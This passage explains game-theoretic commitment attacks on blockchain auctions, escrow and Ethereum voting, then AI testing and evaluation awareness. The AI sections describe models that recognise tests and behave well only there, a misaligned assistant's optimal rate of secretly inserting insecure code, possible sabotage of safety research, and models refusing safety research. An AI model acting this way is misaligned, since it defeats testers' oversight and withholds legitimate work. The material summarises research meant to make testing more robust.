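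Side agreements are harder to detect. Suppose a firm locks $1 million in a contract that destroys the money if the firm cuts its price. If a partner has privately agreed to refund the loss, the firm can cut its price anyway. A contract also binds only the account and the money it controls, so a bidder whose contract commits them to a low bid might place a high one from another account.

Contracts also can't detect events outside the blockchain. Parfit's hitchhiker could lock his $1,000 in a contract that pays the driver when the hitchhiker reaches town, but the contract would need an *oracle*, a service that reports outside facts to it. The driver would have to trust the oracle.

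### Contracts in a known order

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models games in which several players can deploy contracts. Each game is a tree in which every branching point belongs to one player, who chooses the next branch. A contract is a *cut* that removes some of its owner's later moves but leaves at least one wherever the owner has to choose.

The players deploy their contracts in a known order before the game begins. Each player reads the earlier contracts before choosing a cut, and an earlier contract can specify different cuts for different later contracts. Access is no longer strictly one-way, because the second player reads the first contract before writing their own, and the first contract then reads the second and acts on it.

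Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach solve the game by adding every possible cut to the tree as an opening move and applying backward induction. This gives a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which the choice a player makes at each point is a best response from there on, given the moves the contracts have left open.

With one contract, the result is the ordinary Stackelberg outcome. For example, suppose one player can keep a coin or give it to a second player, who can then destroy them both. Without contracts, the first player keeps the coin because the second player's threat is not credible. If the second player can deploy a contract that triggers destruction unless the second player receives the coin, the first player hands it over.

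With two contracts, the first deployer can also punish the second for choosing the wrong contract. The outcome is a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader commits to a reply to each action the follower might take. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Rose can deploy a contract that cooperates if Bill's contract commits him to cooperate, and defects otherwise. This produces cooperation for the same reason that Bill's "copy her move" does.

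The tree with all its cuts grows exponentially with the size of the original game, so Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach ask when a faster method exists. The table gives their results and some earlier ones for players who don't randomise. *Perfect information* means that players always know which moves others have made.

| Contracts | Information | Difficulty of finding the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
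| None | Perfect | Time proportional to the size of the tree |
| One or two | Perfect | Time proportional to the size of the tree times its number of endings |
| Three | Perfect | Conjectured to be NP-complete |
| One, with three players | Imperfect | NP-complete |
| Unlimited | Perfect | PSPACE-hard, which is probably harder still |

The fast method for two contracts works up from the bottom of the tree, collecting the outcomes that the first deployer can force. She can force an outcome that needs the second player's cooperation if she can threaten that player with a worse outcome.

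The proof for imperfect information encodes a logic circuit in the game. The contract's owner sets the circuit's inputs by removing moves, and the other players' preferences make backward induction compute the output. She gets her good payoff only if the output is true, so finding her best contract requires determining whether any inputs make it true, which is an NP-complete problem. With more contracts, additional players take turns setting inputs, some trying to make the output true and others to make it false.

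These results offer little protection against attack, because an attacker needs only a contract that earns more than honest play, not the best possible one. In an auction, such a contract can be very simple.

### An auction with three bidders

*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies auctions of several identical items. Blockchains hold such auctions constantly, because each block (a batch of transactions) has limited space and users bid for a place in it.

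Suppose a seller has two identical items. An item is worth $60 to Ann, $100 to Ben and $130 to Cleo, and all three bidders know these values. The two highest bidders each win an item and pay what they bid. Ann won't bid more than $60, so Ben and Cleo bid $60.01 each and the seller receives $120.02.

Now suppose the bidders can deploy contracts and Cleo goes first. Her contract bids two cents if Ann and Ben have both deployed contracts that bid one cent. Otherwise it bids $60.01, as she would have done anyway.

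If both comply, Cleo wins an item for two cents, and Ann and Ben tie for the other, which the auction awards at random. Ann complies because she prefers an even chance of an almost free item to certain loss. Ben gets about $50 on average from the random draw and $39.99 if he refuses, so he complies too. The seller receives three cents.

Ann can do the same if she goes first, but she needs a harsher threat. Her contract bids $100.01 unless the others comply. That would shut Ben out and force Cleo to pay about $100, leaving her with $30. Cleo expects $65 from the lottery, so she complies. Without a contract, nobody would believe Ann, because she would lose $40 by carrying out the threat.

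The table shows average payoffs, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| | Ordinary auction | Cleo deploys first | Ann deploys first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Ben | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Cleo | 70 | 130 | 65 |
| Seller | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 230 | 210 | 175 |

If Ben goes first, the attack fails. He can't make refusal costly for Cleo, because she only has to outbid Ann. She would get $70 by refusing, compared with $65 from the lottery.

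Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that a lottery may be better than an auction when buyers value the items similarly, but their comparison counts only the buyers' gains. If we also count the seller's, the lottery is worse here, because Ann may get an item that Ben or Cleo values more.

### When the auction attack works

In larger auctions, the leader may have to buy off the bidders with the highest values by promising them free items. Suppose there are *n* bidders and *m* items, and *k* of the items go free to the leader and her allies. Everyone else enters a lottery for the remaining *m* − *k*. A bidder with value *v* then compares

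*v*(*m* − *k*)/(*n* − *k*) with *v* − *w*,

where *w* is the highest value among the bidders who would lose the ordinary auction. The lottery is better when

*v*/*w* < (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − *m*).

In the three-bidder auction, the right side of the inequality is 2. When Cleo leads, Ben complies because his ratio is 100/60, or about 1.67, which is below 2. When Ben leads, Cleo's ratio is 2.17, so she refuses.

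Landis and Schwartzbach state that their version of this condition almost always holds in large auctions with up to 53 per cent more bidders than items, if values are drawn uniformly at random. This looks too strong, and the proof uses a higher power in one formula than the lemma it relies on. Uniform draws are evenly spaced on average, and evenly spaced values make the two sides of the condition equal, so for any fixed share of free items it should hold only about half the time. In the paper's three-bidder example, with values of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the middle bidder gains only half of the smallest unit of currency by complying with the highest bidder. The condition is more likely to hold for a leader who sees the values before choosing *k*.

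The attack also works on auctions in which winners pay the highest losing bid, and on EIP-1559, the fee system that Ethereum adopted in 2021. Under EIP-1559, each user pays a base fee, which the network destroys, and may add a tip for whoever produces the block. The attack can remove most of the tips, but not the base fee. The network also adjusts the base fee to keep blocks half full on average, and when a block has room for everyone, users have no reason to compete for space. Bidders who dislike risk are harder to recruit, because joining the attack means accepting a lottery.

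### Mechanisms that resist

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) calls a game *Stackelberg resilient* if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can deploy contracts, in any order. Checking this is hard in general but easy for two-player games with perfect information. The paper compares two *escrow* contracts, which hold a buyer's money until a sale is complete.

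In the first, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of a file, and both sides leave a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract checks the file against the fingerprint, and whoever was dishonest loses their deposit. Suppose the file is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and each deposit is $30. The buyer gains $40 from an honest sale.

The seller can deploy a contract that sends the right file only if the buyer has committed to disputing it, and otherwise sends a wrong one. A buyer who complies loses the deposit but still gains $10, while one who refuses gains nothing. This works only if the buyer can deploy a contract too, because a buyer who couldn't commit would accept the right file after receiving it. Being able to commit therefore makes the buyer worse off here.

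The seller gets $60 either way, so the attack matters only against sellers who will hurt a buyer when it costs them nothing. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that sellers will do this. In this simplified version, a deposit above $40 would stop the attack, but they note that in the full version it works regardless of the deposit's size.

The second escrow contract comes from *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020). If the buyer disputes a delivery and the seller contests the dispute, both leave deposits and an oracle decides who was honest. Suppose the price and the deposits are $60 and the oracle errs one time in ten. A seller who provoked a false dispute would win $60 nine times in ten and lose $60 the other time, for an average of $48. An honest sale brings in $60, so the seller has no reason to provoke a dispute. Landis and Schwartzbach prove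 this contract resilient if the oracle is right more than half the time, the deposits are within a suitable range, and transaction fees are negligible. They also prove that if a game is resilient when several players can deploy contracts, it stays resilient when fewer can.

### Threatening Ethereum's voters

*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar weakness in how Ethereum agrees on its ledger. Every 12 seconds, one participant proposes a new block and a committee votes for the latest block it has seen. Voters earn part of their reward only if the next proposer includes their votes.

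The next proposer can therefore commit to including only votes for an older block. Voters who want their full reward then vote for the older block, the latest block drops out of the ledger, and the proposer can take the profits from the dropped block's transactions. Sarenche and colleagues estimate that removing one block would earn the proposer about €170 extra, or 56 per cent more than usual.

In the simplest version of the attack, voters can defeat the proposer by refusing together. Sarenche and colleagues also propose a lasting remedy, in which the next committee, rather than a single proposer, certifies which votes arrived on time. They prove that under mild assumptions this system has an equilibrium in which the ledger stays secure, though the proof doesn't rule out worse ones.

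### The race to deploy first

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that being able to deploy a contract first never hurts a player, because the player can always deploy an empty one. The read party in a guessing game has no such option, because it can't stop the reader from seeing its code.

In the auction, Cleo gets $130 if she deploys first and $65 if Ann does, so both have reason to hurry. But the faster party may not deploy first, because a block's proposer chooses the order of its transactions. Deploying a contract is a transaction, so a proposer could put its own contract ahead of a rival's.

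Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the disadvantage of committing late with the sealed letters in which British prime ministers tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear attack destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation would ordinarily deter an attack. But suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already committed to attacking if it orders retaliation. The order would then cause the attack it was meant to prevent, while a letter forbidding retaliation would leave Britain vulnerable.

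With three players, a late contract may also not protect an ally. In one of Landis and Schwartzbach's games, the first player threatens the second with a move that would let the third decide the outcome. The threat works if the third player deploys its contract last, because everyone knows it would then choose its own favourite outcome. The third player can prevent this by committing earlier to a choice that the second finds acceptable.

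*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) avoids the race by having a central contract collect everyone's commitments. Each player deposits money and submits a *reaction function*, which gives that player's action for every combination of the others' actions. The central contract then looks for a combination of actions consistent with all the functions and carries it out.

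In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit "match the other". Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with this, and the model assumes that the players expect the one they prefer. Neither gains by switching to "always defect", because the other would match it. A player who matches also can't end up as the only cooperator. For a public project, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend that each player match the average contribution of the others, rounded down. If one player then refuses to pay, everyone's contribution falls to zero, so free-riding gains nothing.

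### Theory and practice

The attacks described here come from mathematical models. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) designed another attack for decentralised exchanges, where traders swap cryptocurrencies through smart contracts. Their contract lets the first vendor charge a monopoly price, but they consider it infeasible to deploy today because the set of instructions available to contracts on blockchains is too limited.

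A contract can't always determine whether a rival's contract will comply, because no program can predict in general what every other program will do. This obstacle is less serious because the contract can instead require one exact text and check for it, as CliqueBot does.

The attack on Ethereum's voters may be closer to practice. The proposer needs only a credible threat that the voters know about. Sarenche and colleagues note that over 90 per cent of Ethereum's validators (the participants who propose blocks and vote) already run add-on software to outsource block building, and that someone could easily extend it to carry the proposer's instructions.

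## AI systems tested before use: when the code that is read may not be the code that acts

A company that tests an AI system is the reader, like Alice, because it can watch the system in a sandbox and then decide whether to use it. The system is the read party, and it has no reliable way to inspect the company's plans.

Testers rarely get to read a program they can understand, though. A large language model is a file of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can work out from those numbers everything the model will do. Testers therefore mostly give the model tasks and examine its answers. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) count a method as testing if some of the crucial information comes from observed behaviour, and contrast this with mathematical proofs about a system.

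Alice's sandbox revealed the very action that the assistant would later take. A real test run shows only what the system did on that occasion, and a system with private dice may act differently next time. Suppose that Bobble's assistant cooperates with probability *q* on each run and can't tell a test from real use. Alice hands over her money only if it cooperates in all of *n* test runs. With the earlier payoffs of 25 for cooperating and 150 for stealing, Bobble averages

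*q*<sup>*n*</sup>(150 − 125*q*).

With a single run, Bobble's payoff is highest at *q* = 0.6, where it is 45 instead of the 25 that an honest assistant would earn. Alice would lose on average by trusting such an assistant, so she would walk out. With five or more runs, Bobble does best by being honest (*q* = 1). Repeated tests can therefore make up for the randomness, as long as the assistant behaves the same way in a test as in the real case.

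### Three ways to test the wrong thing

A third danger, besides fake code and code changed after sharing, is that the system might be able to tell a simulation from reality (Kovařík et al., 2023).

If the code is fake or altered, the file the tester read is not the one in use. For example, some HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a later update. A tester can guard against this by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested file and the one in use, if the developer allows it. Even honest developers may have outsiders test a version that differs from the final product. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested a pre-release snapshot of the model Claude Opus 4.5 for the UK's AI Security Institute (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

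A fingerprint doesn't help if the system recognises tests, because the same file can behave well in the sandbox and badly outside it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and temporarily lowered emissions. Such behaviour can also arise unintentionally. The 2025 paper describes an experiment in which researchers checked the replication rates of digital organisms in particular episodes, to stop them from evolving to replicate quickly. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the other episodes.

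Duclaux and colleagues relate this problem to undetectable deviations. If the reader sees only how a program behaves on test inputs, the program can do anything on other inputs undetected. Testing can therefore deter bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish real inputs from test inputs.

### How much recognition is too much

Suppose that Alice always tests, and that the assistant recognises a test with probability *δ*. It cooperates when it recognises a test and defects otherwise, so it steals her money if it passes. Bobble then gets 150 with probability *δ* and nothing the rest of the time. An honest assistant would earn 25, so defection pays when

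150*δ* > 25, or *δ* > 1/6.

The same fraction, one in six, appeared in the inspection equilibrium as the share of assistants Alice could leave uninspected. If the assistant recognises one test in ten, Alice has to test about 93 per cent of the time to deter Bobble, instead of 83 per cent. If it recognises more than one in six, even constant testing won't deter Bobble, so she keeps her money in the bank. Bobble then loses its 25 too, so even a selfish developer would prefer an assistant that can't recognise tests, provided it could prove this to Alice.

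More tests help if the assistant has to recognise each one independently. With five tests, the assistant gains from defecting only if its chance of recognising each one is above about 70 per cent. With a hundred tests, that threshold rises to about 98 per cent. But if all the tests share a telltale feature, an assistant that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

The threshold of 1/6 applies to an assistant that defects unless it recognises a test. A more cautious assistant could cooperate unless it was sure it was in real use. It would pass every test, and Bobble would gain from it even if it were only rarely sure, because it would earn 25 when it cooperated and 150 when it defected.

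### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

Kovařík, Petersen and their co-authors analyse these possibilities in a larger example in their 2025 paper. They claim that testers of advanced systems must allow for systems that understand their situation and act strategically, and that game theory can help to find the weak steps in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. They assume only that the system behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, not that it is conscious or has real desires.

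In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times, but only if every test produces secure code. The company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would rather write code with security holes.

A naive safety case assumes that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code at some fixed rate, such as 1 per cent. Such an assistant would almost certainly fail at least one of the 1,000 tests. If the assistant passes them all, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000.

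If the assistant is strategic and can always recognise a test, it passes every time whether or not it is misaligned. The company therefore learns nothing from the result, and the chance of misalignment is still 50 per cent.

If the assistant is strategic but can't tell tests from real use, it has to choose one probability *p* of writing insecure code for both. Suppose that it gains 1 from each insecure program in real use, and nothing from secure programs or from being left on the shelf. It then maximises

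(1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup> × 10,000*p*,

which gives *p* = 1/1,001. A misaligned assistant then passes all the tests about 37 per cent of the time, and if it does, it writes about ten insecure programs. For a company that started at 50 per cent, a clean record lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 27 per cent. That is a long way from 1 in 20,000, but testing has still limited the damage to about ten insecure programs out of 10,000.

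This result depends on the assistant gaining nothing from honest use. Testing deters a system much better if honest use is worth something to it. Under the paper's general formula, if the assistant values one secure program at more than about a thousandth of what it gets from an insecure one, it does best never to write insecure code. Bobble's payoff from honest use is a sixth of its payoff from theft, which is why five tests were enough to keep it honest.

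The paper also considers an assistant that occasionally sees a sure sign of whether it is being tested or used. If real use often contains such a sign, a misaligned assistant may do best to write secure code until it sees one. It then passes every test, however many are added. If tests often contain a sign but real use rarely does, an input with no sign is probably real, so the assistant may do best to defect on it. Extra tests can then catch it. Testers therefore have particular reason to worry about signs that occur only in real use.

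This all assumes that testers recognize insecure code when they see it. A misaligned assistant that can do harm they would overlook will do that instead of behaving well, and will still pass. Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from their simplified models that enough tests can make harm arbitrarily small.

### How often models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that evaluation awareness had increased during an experimental training run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, traces the increase to a part of the model o3's training that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training.

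On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, even though the training included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

The 20.6 per cent figure is slightly above 1/6, but it isn't an estimate of *δ*, the chance that a system recognises a test and therefore behaves well. A model can recognise a test without saying so, or say so and still misbehave. In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose during this training, although the model often reasoned about how its answers would be graded or monitored.

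There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo Research's work, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two findings from the same year that complicate this. Knecht and colleagues found that a model's statements that it is in a test have little effect on its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. These findings are compatible with Hobbhahn's if what a model writes about a test is a poor guide to what drives its behaviour.

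For the same reason, it isn't necessarily good news when a model says less often that it is being tested. In one of OpenAI's tests, which checks whether a model will falsify a log, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9 per cent of samples late in the capabilities training to 2.7 per cent in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or just stopped writing down its reasoning about grading and oversight. The same doubt applies to figures that Forkast, a news site, attributes to Apollo Research. A version of GPT-5.5 mentioned that it was in an alignment test in 43 per cent of samples, compared with 16 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

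Another method is to ask models directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, chosen beforehand because they worked best for that model. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, while guessing would score 0.5. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall.

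Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly. The scores also depend on the choice of transcripts. Every model they checked, regardless of developer, rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models, so some of the apparent recognition may be a reaction to style.

Researchers can also look inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they use it.

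### Making tests look real

Souly and colleagues tried to make tests harder to recognise. They used a language model to simulate the users and software around the model under test, and copied the tools and message format of Claude Code, a commercial programming assistant. They then asked models to pick out the simulation from pairs of transcripts, one from the institute's everyday use of Claude Code and one from a simulation of similar work. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, and most scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

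The models could still recognise the tests that mattered most, in which they had an opportunity to sabotage safety research. The simulated surroundings were the same, so the models probably recognised these tests from the task itself. Such high-stakes work is rare in real use, so a model has reason to suspect a test when it is given some. Souly and colleagues point out that the test would still be a fair guide to a model's behaviour if the model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use.

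Across these tests, the snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. The team found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested, although the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. But a model that would sabotage research only when confident of escaping detection could have produced the same results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions another case, in which an outside tester declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

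### Objections and replies

One objection Kovařík and colleagues answer in the 2025 paper is that these worries can wait until there is more evidence that AI systems scheme against their testers. They reply that successful scheming might go unnoticed and that solutions take time to develop.

Another objection is that the problem will be easy to solve because developers will always be able to make tests look real or detect deception by examining a model's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues regard this as speculation about future methods and systems. They add that an advanced system might also adapt to internal examination, though this may be harder than adapting to an ordinary test. Souly and colleagues' results support the objection for routine programming but not for high-stakes tasks.

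*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* gives an encouraging example of internal methods. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. However, they had created the problem themselves, so they knew what to look for. Outside testers often can't try such methods because they have no access to the model's internals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that outside testers now need this access, because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests that observe only behaviour.

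Some critics say that testing will fail against superintelligent systems, so better tests will only create false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues accept that a more capable system might notice more clues about whether it is being tested, but they consider the evidence far from conclusive. Their own analysis still gives the critics a good argument, because a patient system can pass any number of tests if real use contains clear signs often enough that it is not a test.

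### Can language models read programs?

A tester could avoid sampling if the system's strategy were ordinary code that somebody could read, and language models might do the reading. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well they do this on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict from each program's code whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

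The researchers removed all comments so that the models couldn't rely on them. In a second version, they also replaced the names of the programs' classes, because those names could reveal a well-known strategy. In a third, they scrambled every name in the code. The table shows the accuracy of several models. The researchers told most of these models to reason step by step, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 do so by design.

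| Model | Original names | Class names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Step-by-step reasoning made a large difference. Without it, Mistral Small scored only 40.2 per cent on the original code. Programs that use random numbers were harder to predict than other programs.

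Suppose Alice relied on a model to read Bobble's code and trusted every assistant that the model judged honest. If the model reads each program correctly with probability *p*, an honest assistant earns 25*p* on average and a dishonest one earns 150(1 − *p*). Honesty earns at least as much if *p* is at least 6/7, or about 86 per cent. The first three models in the table just reach that level with the original names, but none does with all names scrambled. This is only a rough comparison, because a model may misread honest and dishonest programs at different rates, and newer models probably read code better. But Bobble would also have a reason to write misleading code, whereas most of these 239 programs were written without one.

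### Programs that models write for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies only to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped, including through the way they wrote their code. Each match lasted ten stages. At each stage, both players submitted a program after seeing the opponent's previous one, and the programs played ten rounds of a game.

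One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 by taking a coin of its own colour, but loses 2 when the opponent takes one. Players therefore cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs' strategies. The cooperative players mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied parts of their opponent's program. The deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other types did, and only they used feints regularly. All three types generally scored highest against cooperative players, but the deceptive players did not substantially outscore their opponents.

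The researchers also calculated what would happen if the types that earned more became more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive players could become established, depending on the starting mixture.

Access in these matches was two-way. Each program received the other's code when it ran, and each model could study the other's previous program. The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they relied more on how the opponent had played.

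Hiding one player's code would turn this into a test of one-way access. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theory predicts that good players would both defect, as with Rose and Bill. Over ten rounds, however, the read party can submit a program that begins by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. The reader's best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. With the usual payoffs, the reader then gets 32 and the read party 27, whereas each would get 10 if both always defected.
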